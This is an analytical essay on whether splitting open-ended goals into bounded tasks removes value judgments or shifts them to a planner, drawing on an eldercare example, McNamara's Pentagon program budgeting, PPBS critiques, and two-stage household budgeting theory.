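# Does splitting an open-ended goal into bounded tasks remove value judgments or move them?

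## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Task decomposition is the practice of splitting a large goal into smaller pieces of work that different people or machines can finish separately. Governments, firms and households have long done this, and AI developers now do it too, often by having one system hand out work to many others. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, some people hope that splitting a goal into enough small jobs will also remove the need for an assistant to know most of what its user cares about. An assistant with a large, vague goal seems to need that knowledge, which no one has managed to write down in full, but one with a small, definite job needs to know very little. Paul Christiano's assistants that learn only narrow preferences and Eric Drexler's plan for cancer research without a definition of human welfare both depend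 on some version of this hope.

The obvious objection is that someone must still choose the jobs, divide the money among them and decide when to stop, and the difficult value judgments may move into those decisions. Cases from planning, economics and AI can test both the hope and the objection, but only if words like "goal" and "preference" keep the same meaning throughout. An ordinary family problem is enough to define these terms.

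### Four tasks for an assistant

Helen lives four hours from her father, who is 79 and lives alone. She asks an assistant to look after him for the next ten years. For now, it doesn't matter whether the assistant is a person or an AI system.

Helen is the *principal*, the person or body the assistant works for. This report assumes that her father's wishes count because Helen wants them to, though one could argue that he should be the principal, since he has to live with the results. Her request is an *open-ended goal*, meaning that its wording does not settle what would count as reaching it. "Cure cancer" and "run a good school" are also open-ended goals. A *bounded task* has a stated result, limited resources and an end, like fitting a rail beside the bath by the end of March for under £300.

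A *decomposition* is a particular way of splitting a goal into tasks, and most goals have several. Helen's could be split into booking the medical appointments, managing the medicines, adapting the house and arranging visits. To do each task well, the assistant has to know her father's preferences. For the appointments, it has to know that he hates mornings and trusts one particular doctor. For the medicines, it has to know whether he would rather have a labelled pill box or a phone call. He will not have builders in the house while he is at home, and he does not want a rail that looks as if it came from a hospital. Sundays are good for visits, but his sister-in-law is a poor choice of visitor.

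These are *local preferences*, the things a principal wants within one task and can state without mentioning the other tasks. A stranger could collect them in an afternoon. None of them concerns what Helen thinks makes a good old age, and an assistant could apparently do all four jobs well without knowing her view on that.

### What someone still has to decide

The list of four came from a *planner*, which is the person, rule or AI system that chooses the tasks, divides resources among them and decides when to stop. These three choices are the *planning decisions*, and Helen's case requires all of them. A rule such as "spend the same on every task" can be a planner, or part of one.

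The choice of tasks depends on whether the assistant is there only for her father's health or also to see that he has company. The task "arrange visits" describes a different job in each case. If only health matters, a visit is a check that he has taken his pills, and fifteen minutes will do. If company matters too, the visitor should stay for a game of cards.

Suppose £6,000 a year remains after the fixed costs. It could pay for a carer every morning and a sensor that detects falls, or it could keep her father's car on the road and cover taxis for the days when he should not drive. The choice depends on how much extra risk of a fall Helen would accept so that her father can keep getting himself to his club. This is a *global tradeoff*, meaning how much of one thing the principal would give up for another when the two fall under different tasks. Neither the person fitting the rail nor the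 taxi firm can answer that question. Giving £3,000 to each side also answers it, but there is no particular reason to think Helen would choose that split.

The last decision is when the care is good enough. A *completion test* is the rule someone uses to declare a task or a goal finished. The rail is finished when it is on the wall and holds his weight, which is easy to check. "No emergency admissions this year" would be just as easy to check for the whole goal, but a man who never leaves his armchair might pass it. Helen does not need the best possible care, but settling for "good enough", which philosophers call satisficing, does not reduce what she needs to know here. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that an end too vague to maximise is also too vague to satisfice. Someone has to decide what counts as enough, because the vague end does not specify it.

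If the assistant is an AI system, there is also an *overseer*, the person or system that rates its work during training or use. Helen would be the overseer if she marked each week's work as good or bad. She might also be the planner, but the roles differ, and an overseer who sees one task at a time may never see the budget.

A *value judgment* is a choice that the facts and the stated goal don't settle, because people could reasonably rank the outcomes differently. Not every planning decision is a value judgment. If the pharmacy delivers free of charge, the assistant can drop "collect prescriptions" from the list without consulting anyone's values. Finding out how many planning decisions are like that one, and how many are like the £6,000, requires checking case by case.

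### Causes and parts

Whether a task list contains value judgments depends a good deal on how the tasks relate to the goal. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes two relations that people tend to group under the word "means". A cloak is a means of covering the body in the cold, and a drug is a means of relieving pain. In both cases the end is already settled and the means brings it about. Other things are constituents of an end, so having them already counts as realising the end, in part or in whole.

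The pill box is a cause of better health because it leads to fewer missed doses, and a pharmacist could say whether it works. Sunday lunch with the grandchildren may also lower his blood pressure, but Helen would list it because she sees such lunches as part of a good old age, which no pharmacist can check. Anyone who lists the parts of a good life is already saying what a good life is, so a planner who includes or omits "company" has made the value judgment before anyone starts on the first task. Some items are both causes and parts. The walk to his club is exercise and also one of the things he stays healthy for, and a planner who records only the exercise may replace the walk with an exercise machine at home.

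The distinction comes out of an old argument about Aristotle. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats choice as dealing with means to ends, and he remarks that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Read plainly, this supports decomposition, since the principal supplies the end and the assistant works out the rest. Wiggins instead reads Aristotle as holding that finding and specifying the end is itself work for the intellect. Aurel Kolnai had gone further in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. If Kolnai was right, choosing between two pill boxes is a technical matter, and the practical reasoning in Helen's case is working out what she wants for her father.

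Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks that this line of interpretation misreads Aristotle. She argues that if deliberating about "what conduces to the end" includes deciding what the end is, then Aristotle's distinction between the end and what conduces to it disappears, and he would have had no reason to keep repeating it. She notes that he uses other verbs, such as "search for" and "define", for thinking about what an end consists of. On her reading, nature sets people's ultimate ends, and people do not choose them. Her claim about nature matters more for Helen's case than the choice of verb, since somebody has to do the defining whatever it is called. If nature fixes what a good old age is, then there is a right answer to whether company belongs in it, and the question is not a value judgment in the sense used here. The planner would still have to discover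 the answer, and could get it wrong.

Denying that reason has anything to do with ends does not help the assistant much in avoiding all this. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Fehige then treats a person's ends as the things dear to her, those that would please her if she pictured them fully and vividly. This definition tells the assistant to look at what Helen holds dear, but the assistant would have to learn a great deal about that, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

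### Making a vague goal definite

Before anyone can list the means to a vague end, someone has to specify the end, and neither causal knowledge nor rule-following supplies that specification. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates this with Aramis, a French transit system on which public bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. The traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without stops or changes. A commuter might want this built without having settled what exactly to build. Millgram argues that no supplier could bid on a part until someone had finished deciding what the system was. The work can be divided only after that decision, so dividing it cannot replace the decision.

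Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, named the step and first worked it out in a 1990 article on specifying norms. A norm here is any general guide to action, such as "respect patients' choices", and Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, extends the idea to goals. He presents specification as an alternative both to applying a rule deductively and to reasoning from an end to its means. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's definition as three conditions. One can test them on a case where the planner turns Helen's request, "look after my father", into "keep him living in his own house, with company on most days and a weekly check of his medicines".

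- Whatever satisfies the narrower version must also satisfy the original, if one reads both as having no exceptions. A planner who does everything in the longer sentence must thereby have looked after him.
- The narrower version must add substance: where, when, how, by whom, to whom. "In his own house" and "on most days" do this.
- The additions must bear on the original. "And repaint the garage" would fail.

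Doing all four tasks may not amount to looking after him. If the goal includes company and "arrange visits" means pill checks, every task could pass its completion test while the goal went unmet. We cannot tell whether the tasks are enough by inspecting them, because that depends on what the goal includes.

Richardson's account also offers some encouragement to people who hope to avoid global tradeoffs. People usually resolve a conflict between two norms by weighing them, but Richardson objects that weighing by intuition is arbitrary. He would make the norms more specific, which often, though not always, removes the conflict. Suppose Helen's father refuses a stairlift. "Respect his wishes" conflicts with "keep him safe". But "respect his wishes about the house as long as he understands the risk" may not conflict with "overrule him only to prevent a likely and serious injury", and nobody had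 to decide how many falls his dignity is worth. Richardson thinks that once the norms are specific enough, it will often be plain what to do, which is very close to what people want from a bounded task.

Furlan objects that the planner has merely done the ranking earlier, when adding the clauses. Some norm had to give way then, and something had to determine which. Any norm can also be specified in many ways, so a planner needs some way to compare them. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about medical ethics, arguing that specifying principles and weighing them both depend on a view of what is good and bad for people. Richardson himself had seen part of the difficulty. He observed in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that the best way to specify any end depends partly on other, possibly conflicting, ends. For example, how long a visitor should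 stay depends partly on what else Helen's father does with his week.

The objection seems right about the stairlift. "Likely and serious" could mean one chance in three or one in fifty, and Helen's choice between them will reflect how she ranks safety against independence. Specifying is still useful because Helen can read the clause, object to it and show it to her father, which she cannot do with a planner's hunch about how to weigh these values.

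### Four things that can happen to a value judgment

Suppose Helen has a brother, Tom, who shares all her local preferences, including the one about the sister-in-law. They disagree about one global tradeoff, because Helen puts their father's safety first and Tom puts his independence first. The question is what happens to this disagreement when the goal is split into tasks.

It may *disappear*. Perhaps breaking "safety" into particular hazards shows that nearly all the danger is in the bathroom, and that a £300 rail deals with it while letting him wash without help. Both would buy the rail, and neither would then want the morning carer. We have evidence that it has disappeared when principals with different rankings choose the same plan after each has seen the realistic alternatives. It isn't enough that the planner produces the same plan for both, because a planner who ignored them both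 would do that too.

It may become *smaller*. If the rail solves the problem in the bathroom but not on the stairs, Helen and Tom may now differ over £1,000 instead of £6,000. Showing this would mean asking Helen how much worse she finds Tom's preferred plan than her own, before and after the split. Money is at best a rough guide, since the last £1,000 may decide whether he keeps the car.

The value judgment may *move to the planner*. The rail fitter, the pharmacist and the driver can all work from local preferences, but Helen's plan includes a carer and Tom's includes taxis. One can test for this by changing only the ranking that the planner works from and checking whether the task list, the budget or the completion test changes. It is also worth telling the people who do the tasks about the ranking. If their work improves, the tasks depended on more than local preferences, and some of the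 judgment stayed with them.

Or the judgment is *still made but goes unnoticed*. A care agency sells a standard package of two short visits a day, and its form has no box for companionship. Neither the agency nor Helen weighed companionship against anything else, yet her father's week now reflects a ranking that puts it last. Detecting this requires a second reasonable decomposition. If every task passes its completion test under both, Helen strongly prefers one of the two results, and no one can say when anybody chose between them, then the choice was made by default.

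These outcomes can overlap, since a single judgment can both shrink and move. Disappearance and unnoticed choice are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in either case the people involved would honestly say that no hard decision came up. A smooth project built from small tasks is therefore weak evidence for either one until someone shows the principal what a different decomposition would have produced.

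## The Pentagon's program budget of the 1960s

In 1961 the US Defense Department began doing for national security roughly what Helen's planner did for her father. Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, had been president of the Ford Motor Company. He brought in economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force. They sorted the department's work into *programs*, each defined by a purpose, and compared the options within each program by cost and effectiveness. National security is a very open-ended goal. The department was spending around $50 billion a year on it, and officials had to defend their choices to Congress in writing, so we can see fairly well what happened to the value judgments.

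### Values at the top, facts below

The idea behind the program budget goes back to Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people in organisations make decisions. Simon described an organisation's purposes as a chain in which each purpose is a means to the one above it and an end for the one below. A fire crew hoses a burning building to put out the fire, the fire department puts out fires to reduce the town's losses, and the town wants smaller losses to serve some larger purpose.

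Values come in at the top of the chain of means and ends, and facts lower down. According to TheorizeIt's summary of Simon's theory, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, people in high positions decide "what" and people in low positions decide "how". Only decree or agreement can validate an end, but experience can show whether a means works. An organisation can therefore hand the lower links to separate units, which leaves each unit with less to think about. A fire crew, for example, has to know which hydrant works, but it can let the council decide whether a second fire engine is worth a smaller library.

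Simon was more cautious than this sketch suggests. He insisted that deciding does not stop once someone has set an organisation's general purpose, because it continues at every level and is closely tied to carrying out the work. He also warned that an organisation's highest goals are often incomplete or contradictory, and that people often can't trace how their daily work serves the ultimate objective.

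Before McNamara, the Pentagon barely had a chain linking broad goals to specific tasks. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compared the armed services to a college student living on his father's money. The student does not divide a fixed sum between law books and a car. He asks for each separately, and what he gets depends on what he asks for and how he has spent money before. The services likewise submitted their "requirements", and officials and Congress tried to remove the unnecessary ones, but people rarely asked whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Critics at the time also complained that the services' jobs depended on whether they travelled by land, sea or air and had little to do with strategic purpose. Minuteman missiles in Air Force silos and Polaris missiles in Navy submarines had much the same job, but each competed for money mainly with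 other things its own service wanted.

McNamara's staff put both missiles, along with the long-range bombers, into one program called Strategic Retaliatory Forces. Other programs covered the defence of North America against air and missile attack, the "general purpose" forces for conventional war, and the aircraft and ships for carrying troops overseas. Planners projected each program's forces and costs several years ahead.

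### Two hundred warheads

The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office made many of the comparisons. Alain Enthoven, who went on to run the office, and K. Wayne Smith, who worked there, included a calculation for the strategic program in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The task was "assured destruction", the ability to do enough damage after a Soviet nuclear attack to deter any Soviet leader from starting one. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, officials judged this task complete if American forces could destroy half of Soviet industry and kill 20 to 25 percent of the population.

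The analysts then estimated the damage from a given number of one-megaton warheads reaching their targets. Enthoven and Smith print these results among others:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

A hundred warheads would kill about 37 million people. They would meet the test's requirement for industry but not the one for population. Two hundred would meet both, though only at the lower end of the range for population.

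The remaining task is to find the cheapest way of delivering the warheads, which a comparison of cost and effectiveness can settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile in a silo costs $10 million, has a 40 percent chance of surviving the Soviet attack and an 80 percent chance of working afterwards. Delivering one warhead then takes about three missiles and costs about $31 million. A submarine missile costs twice as much but has a 90 percent chance of surviving and the same chance of working, so a delivered warhead costs about $28 million. Delivering two hundred warheads would cost about $6.3 billion from silos and $5.6 billion from submarines. An admiral and an Air Force general who agree on little else can both check this calculation without knowing how many army divisions McNamara would give up for another submarine.

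Within the program, Simon's chain worked as intended. The analysts needed a criterion to meet and some facts about missiles, and they could set aside most of what Americans wanted from their government.

### What the analysts could not calculate

Enthoven and Smith describe the test itself as a judgment that the Secretary of Defense reached and that the President, Congress and "apparently" the general public accepted. Small changes in the test greatly change the number of warheads required. If killing 15 percent of the population had been enough, 100 warheads would have met the test, halving the required force. At 25 percent, the upper end of the officials' own range, 200 warheads would have been too few, and the number needed, based on the table, is somewhere under 300.

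Each extra warhead in the table does less additional damage, but that alone doesn't settle where to stop. The State Department note mentions these sharply diminishing returns, and Enthoven and Smith give them as the main reason for stopping at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 Polaris submarines and some 500 bombers. How sharply the returns diminish, however, depends on which column one reads. Going from 200 warheads to 400 adds only four percentage points to the industry destroyed but nine to the population killed, and each extra warhead still kills about three-quarters as many people as each warhead in the second hundred did. Which column matters is partly a factual question about what Soviet leaders feared, which nobody could observe. It also depends on how much risk of war one would accept to save a billion dollars, and on whether one thinks a country may threaten to kill fifty million people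 at all.

Dividing money between programs was even harder, because no one could convert their results into a common unit. Analysts measured retaliation by the damage it would do to the Soviet Union, while they could measure an army division by how long it might help to hold a front in Germany. Economists have worked out formal conditions under which a budget can be divided this way without loss, but the Pentagon's programs were unlikely to meet them. For instance, more transport aircraft let the Army keep more of its troops at home, so the right number of aircraft depended on a decision in another program.

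Facts sometimes narrowed a dispute between programs. Enthoven's office studied anti-ballistic missile systems, which try to shoot down incoming warheads, and compared having none with defending 25 cities or about 52. It concluded that a nuclear exchange would kill a very high number of Americans and Soviets in every case. Even someone who ranked American lives above everything else might then find little worth buying, and could agree with someone who mainly wanted to save money. Some disagreement remained, since "very high" covers a wide range of death tolls. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited system anyway, aimed officially at Chinese missiles.

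Officials also had to decide which programs to have. Enthoven and Rowen describe how, in the 1950s, officials came to think that nuclear weapons would solve most military problems, including limited wars, and cut the forces meant for smaller wars. Branches of the services whose role depended on conventional war had a vested interest in resisting, and they slowed the cuts, partly by claiming that they could deliver atomic weapons too. Enthoven and Rowen thought this resistance useful, and for the same reason they did not want one central group to think up all the contingencies. They preferred competing services "looking for business", with a central staff to choose among the proposals, although by the time the paper appeared they felt they had understated the harm that rivalry did. Their worry applies to anyone who draws up a list of tasks, because comparing the listed tasks will not restore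 something left out.

### Can anyone fix the ends first?

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political economist whom Enthoven and Rowen thank in their preface, had already attacked the idea that a planner can start by settling the values. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. Under the method he attacks, the administrator would first list every related value, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The administrator would then calculate how much of each value is worth how much of every other, and only then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls.

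No one has the time or the information for this, but Lindblom's more basic objection is that people disagree about the values, and even one person usually can't rank them in the abstract. An official can't sensibly say whether employment matters more than stable prices, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. But the official can choose between two actual policies, one with slightly more employment and the other with slightly lower prices, and by choosing finds out what he or she prefers at that margin. So choosing the values and choosing the policy are one activity. Lindblom's table, in the extract in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, describes them as "closely intertwined". If that is right, the values at the top of Simon's chain cannot be settled before the policy is chosen.

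The Pentagon's practice fits Lindblom's argument surprisingly well. By Enthoven and Smith's account, the Pentagon stopped at "20 to 25 percent" mainly because of the cost of going further. It did not derive the figure from a prior theory of deterrence and then work out the cost. In *PPBS*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) distinguishes "pure efficiency", where a technician meets a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed efficiency", where the analyst changes the objective to suit what is affordable. The submarine calculation is pure efficiency, while the choice of 200 warheads over 400 looks much like mixed efficiency. The problem with mixed efficiency is that an analyst who changes the objective may still look like a technician.

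Lindblom's alternative also splits up the work. The administrator pursues one main goal, keeping prices level, along with a few others such as full employment, and ignores most other values for the moment. This is close to working from local preferences, and Lindblom thought officials already behaved this way. He thought the ignored values still mattered, but that other agencies and interest groups would defend many of them and a later round of policy could repair some of the damage. People also did not have to agree on ends to support the same policy. Liberals in Congress backed larger old-age pensions because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives backed them because they wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions.

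That works best when the steps are small and mistakes show up in time to correct them. A price policy that hurts savers brings complaints within the year, but a deterrent that is slightly too weak might give no sign of it until war breaks out, and no one could learn the right threshold by trying several. The case for deliberate analysis seems strongest in this kind of problem, but the analyst also seems to have the least evidence to use.

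In "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" (1969), Wildavsky later attacked the categories used in the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS), calling the fixation on program structure its most pernicious part. An agency had to list all its objectives and file everything it did under them, whether or not anyone had analysed the activity. Most activities serve several purposes, so choosing where to file them is a political act. For example, the Agriculture Department's school lunches used up surplus crops, fed poor children and perhaps helped pupils concentrate. Under "farm income" they compete with grain storage and look pointless once the surplus is gone, while under "child health" they compete with vaccination. Whoever picks the heading decides what the program competes with and how its success is measured, which settles much of the decision before any analyst compares costs. The planner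 made the same kind of choice for Helen by filing her father's walk to the club under "exercise".

The most sweeping criticism came in 1973 from Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, a city planner there. Their "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" rejects the military and space programs' method of first understanding the problem, then gathering information, then working out a solution. The method suits some problems, which Rittel and Webber call *tame*. A chess problem is tame because the player can see when the king is mated. They call social planning problems *wicked*, and two of the ten features they list for wicked problems bear directly on splitting a goal into tasks.

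A wicked problem has no definitive statement. Suppose the problem is poverty. If poverty comes from a weak regional economy, the planner needs facts about industry. If it comes from a lack of skills, the problem is partly one of schools, and a planner who suspects ill health needs other facts. Each statement of the problem implies a kind of solution, so a complete statement would require listing all the solutions in advance. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. The chain of causes has no end and more effort might always improve the result, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or when they decide the result is good enough.

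Rittel and Webber's claim that such problems have no stopping rule seems too strong if taken literally, since the Pentagon stopped at 20 to 25 percent. Their point still holds for where the rule came from. The stopping rule in chess is part of the game, but McNamara had to choose the Pentagon's, and another Secretary who understood the nuclear balance equally well could have chosen a different one.

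### A judgment in plain sight

McNamara's analysts could agree with much of this. They never claimed that arithmetic could determine how much defence is enough. Enthoven and Smith reply that somebody will decide the matter under any system, and that the real choice is between bargaining among the services and using criteria that people can read. They list explicit criteria of the national interest, weighing needs and costs together, and open analysis that all interested parties can check among the ideas behind the program budget.

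Charles Schultze, who directed the federal Bureau of the Budget from 1965 to 1968, answered Lindblom similarly. He agreed that people discover their objectives partly by choosing. But unlike Lindblom, he concluded that if values emerge from comparing concrete options, officials need good comparisons and someone whose job is to argue for efficiency while everyone else argues for a constituency.

The warhead table is good evidence for this reply. McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress, and according to the State Department note, they were publicly known and debated at the time. Gathering the judgment in one place did not make it any easier, but it gave a senator who thought 20 percent too low, or found the whole measure monstrous, a specific number to challenge. Under the old system, that senator would have faced an Air Force requirement for so many missiles and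 a Navy requirement for so many submarines, with the judgment about how much destruction is enough left implicit in the total.

It is less clear how far the published judgments determined the decisions. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that White House aides argued in 1961 that 450 Minuteman missiles would serve as well as the 950 McNamara wanted. When President Kennedy asked about it, McNamara said the aides were right, but that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. If the story is accurate, a large part of the force resulted from the kind of bargaining Enthoven and Rowen had described, and a reader of McNamara's tables could not have known it. The system also had little part in the decade's biggest military decision, as Enthoven and Smith say their office had no prominent role in the Vietnam war.

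Moving a judgment upward can make it visible if the person at the top publishes the real reason for it. The categories got much less scrutiny than the threshold did. A list of programs is harder to dispute than a number because one has to notice what is missing from it.

### Seat belts and arthritis

On 25 August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson extended the system to the civilian government, promising Americans a finer life "at the lowest possible cost". A directive in October applied it to twenty-two agencies, with a suggestion that seventeen more consider adopting it. According to a contributor to The Public Interest, a policy quarterly, agencies had to define their major objectives, analyse alternative ways of reaching them and plan their spending beyond a single year. The contributor remarked that this hardly sounded revolutionary, though it might be both revolutionary and sensible. The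 Spectator (1969) reported a widespread feeling among officials that Johnson had oversold an idea that was far from fully tested.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare made one of the more serious attempts. Its analysts compared programs to prevent deaths from disease and accidents, and found that preventing a death cost under $100 through seat belt promotion and over $40,000 through some cancer programs. Like the warhead table, this comparison was useful to officials. But arthritis rarely kills anyone, so by this measure a program that relieved it was worth almost nothing. The analysts also counted the earnings people would otherwise have lost to illness, which gave arthritis programs more value but made the health of retired people count for little.

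William Gorham, who had come from RAND and the Pentagon to lead this work, told Congress in 1967 that his office had not tried to find out whether another million dollars would do more good in health than in education. He no longer thought such an analysis possible. He said that how much health, how much education and which groups should benefit were "questions of value judgments and politics". He thus excluded the global tradeoffs from his office's comparisons, roughly as the critics had said would happen.

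Foreign policy suited the system even less. The economist Thomas Schelling (1968), who was friendly to this kind of analysis and had worked on nuclear strategy, wrote that hard choices in foreign policy must often rest on judgment. The United States dealt with more than a hundred countries, and events moved so fast that experience soon went out of date. Schelling thought only faith could support optimism about achieving more than a bare minimum of rational management.

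In June 1971 the Nixon administration told agencies that they no longer had to submit program plans and special studies with their budgets. The Defense Department kept its version of the system. The two trials differed in too many other ways for this to prove that defence was a tame problem and welfare a wicked one. RAND had spent more than a decade on defence analysis before McNamara arrived, as Wildavsky pointed out, while most civilian agencies had a few months and hardly any trained staff. In 1973 the political scientist Allen Schick blamed the system's demise on its rushed introduction and its failure to change the routines agencies used to put budgets together. Analysts wrote program memoranda, while budget officers went on preparing the old accounts that Congress voted on.

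The Pentagon had no better answer to "how much is enough?" than the welfare department did, but its Secretary had the authority to set a figure of 20 to 25 percent and have three services plan around it. No one in the civilian agencies could have announced how many preschool places equal one hip operation and expected Congress to accept it.

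## A household budget divided into envelopes

The Pentagon's analysts could compare missiles with each other but not with army divisions. Households face a small version of this problem every week. Some families divide their cash into envelopes marked "food", "travel" and so on, and whoever buys the food spends from that envelope without considering bus fares. Economists have worked out when this does no harm, and the household case is simple enough to trace each value judgment through the arithmetic.

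*Myopic Separability* recounts that Wassily Leontief asked in 1947 when a consumer facing a great many goods could rely on the "man-in-the-street" approach. This means first dividing the money among general categories, such as food and clothing, and only then choosing between bread and apples. Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman developed this into the theory of *two-stage budgeting*. In the first stage, someone divides the money among the envelopes, and in the second, someone, perhaps a different person, spends the money in each one.

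### When the food shopper can work alone

Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, assumed that a household's preferences form a tree. Each category of goods is a branch with its own score, which depends only on the goods in that branch, and the household's overall satisfaction depends only on the branch scores. Economists call such preferences *weakly separable*, which means that the household's ranking of goods inside a category does not depend on what it buys outside the category. If it prefers bread to soup in a week when it stays at home, it also does in a week when it travels.

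Weak separability allows spending in one category to affect how much a household values another. A week of travelling may make everyone hungrier, so that every basket of food is worth more to them. Preferences are still weakly separable if the household ranks the baskets in the same order as before.

Suppose a household has £100 to spend, and to keep the arithmetic easy everything costs £1. It buys two foods, bread and soup, and two kinds of travel, bus rides and train rides. Its preferences are:

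F = √(bread × soup)

T = √(bus rides × train rides)

U = F^a × T^(1−a)

F is the food score, T the travel score and U the household's overall satisfaction. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much food counts compared with travel.

The food shopper does best by spending half of any envelope on bread and half on soup, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. An envelope of £60 buys 30 of each and gives a food score of 30. The travel shopper also spends half on each good, for the same reason.

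The planner has to decide how much goes into each envelope. With £m in the food envelope, F is m/2 and T is (100 − m)/2. Spending one more pound on food raises U by a fraction of about a/m, and taking that pound from travel lowers U by a fraction of about (1 − a)/(100 − m). The gain and loss are equal when the food envelope holds £100a, which is therefore the best amount.

| Household | Bread | Soup | Bus rides | Train rides |
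|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| a = 0.3 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |

The two households buy quite different things, but their shoppers follow the same rule of splitting each envelope in half. The global tradeoff is entirely in a, which only the planner uses. Someone who saw how the shoppers split their envelopes, but not how much was in them, could never tell which household was which.

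A household with ten envelopes and a hundred goods in each would have a thousand goods to consider. With preferences of this form, the planner would need only nine numbers, since the ten weights add up to one, and the shoppers could rely on their local preferences without knowing the weights. But nothing in the example makes those nine numbers easier to find.

The cost of a mistake in a also matters. Giving the first household the second household's envelopes would be as bad for it as taking away about £17 of its £100 and spending the rest perfectly. By the same measure, an even split of £50 each would cost the first household only about £2 and the second about £8. Local mistakes can be just as bad. If a shopper spent the first household's £60 on 50 portions of bread and 10 of soup, the household would lose the equivalent of about £16. So a rough idea of the global tradeoff may be enough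 when the principal's real view is near the middle, and a planner who concentrates on the tradeoff and neglects the shopping could easily do worse.

### When the food depends on the journey

Now suppose the family eats bread on the road, because soup spills. The more it travels, the larger the share of the food envelope it should spend on bread. Say the best share is 40 percent if the family spends £40 on travel, 70 percent if it spends £70, and so on.

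A shopper with a £60 food envelope can no longer choose the right basket without knowing about the rest of the budget. If the household has £100 in all and spends £40 on travel, the right basket is 24 portions of bread and 36 of soup. If it has £130 and spends £70 on travel, it still has £60 for food, but the right basket is 42 portions of bread and 18 of soup. Buying the first basket in the second household would lose about a sixth of the value of its food money.

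The shopper could ask about the travel plans, which is a question of fact. The planner's task is harder. Moving £10 from food to travel now also changes which foods are worth buying, so the planner can't judge the move without details that were supposed to stay inside the food envelope. The Pentagon had this problem with its transport aircraft. Helen's planner would have it too if a visitor who plays cards is best for a father stuck at home, but a lift to the club is better for one who still gets out.

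Sometimes redrawing the categories helps. If the family counts food for the road as travel, it may be able to budget the remaining food separately again. But whoever redraws the categories has to know how food and travel spending affect each other, so the planner needs some knowledge of how the tasks interact before anyone can safely ignore those interactions.

Strotz showed that the tree restricts how prices affect demand, so an observer can check whether a household's preferences fit the tree by looking at how its purchases change with prices. If bread becomes more expensive, the household may take fewer bus and train rides, but only because less money goes into the travel envelope. If the higher bread price changes the mix of buses and trains in some other way, the branches are not separate.

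### Filling the envelopes from two prices

Weak separability lets each shopper spend a filled envelope well without consulting the others, but the planner may still need to know every price in every shop to decide how much goes in each envelope. Ideally, the planner would use a single price for "food" and another for "travel", and leave the details to the shoppers. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) treats whether the shoppers can work alone (decentralization) and whether category prices are enough (price aggregation) as distinct topics.

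In the worked example, the planner needs only one price per category. A unit of the food score costs twice the square root of the prices of bread and soup multiplied together, so it costs £2 when both are £1 and £4 if soup goes up to £4. The planner only needs to know that food has doubled in price. This planner would not change the envelopes, because the formula always gives food the same share of the budget, but a planner for most other households would use the new price to adjust them.

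*Separable Utility and Aggregation* (Gorman, 1959) gives the general conditions for this shortcut to work, which are much stricter than weak separability. With three or more categories, a household's preferences can meet them in essentially two ways, or in a combination of both. First, preferences within each category can be *homothetic*, meaning that at given prices the household buys the goods in the same proportions however much is in the envelope. Second, overall satisfaction can be a plain sum of the categories' contributions, with the value of another pound in each category depending only on the size of its envelope and a single price index.

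Strotz's first paper had made the matter look easier, and Strotz (1959) published a correction, *The Utility Tree*, directly after Gorman's article. Gorman had still not explained how a planner would derive the rule for filling the envelopes. In *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting*, Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) gave a step-by-step procedure and proved that it is consistent exactly when preferences separate into homothetic parts.

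A real family could easily fail the homothetic condition. With bread and soup at £1 a portion, it might first buy 20 portions of bread, so that nobody goes hungry, and spend anything left over on soup. If it has £20 for food, it buys only bread, and when bread doubles in price it needs £40 to eat as before, an increase of 100 percent. If it has £100, it buys 20 portions of bread and 80 of soup, and when bread doubles in price it needs £120, an increase of 20 percent. The planner wants this percentage in order to set the food budget, but the percentage depends on what the food budget is.

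Most families change what they eat as they get richer, so Gorman's conditions probably hold only roughly in practice. This is a smaller problem for the hope about decomposition than it looks, because the planner can ask the shopper what £50 would buy, then what £60 would buy, and settle the envelopes after a few rounds. These rounds take time and make the tasks less independent than the envelopes suggest, but the shopper only has to supply facts and local preferences. Even if all of Gorman's conditions held, the planner would still have to get *a* from somewhere.

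### A price for money instead of a budget

The planner could also drop the envelopes and let every shopper draw on the same account, with one instruction to keep spending as long as the next pound does at least a set amount of good. Economists call that threshold the marginal utility of money, and it limits each shopper's spending much as a price would.

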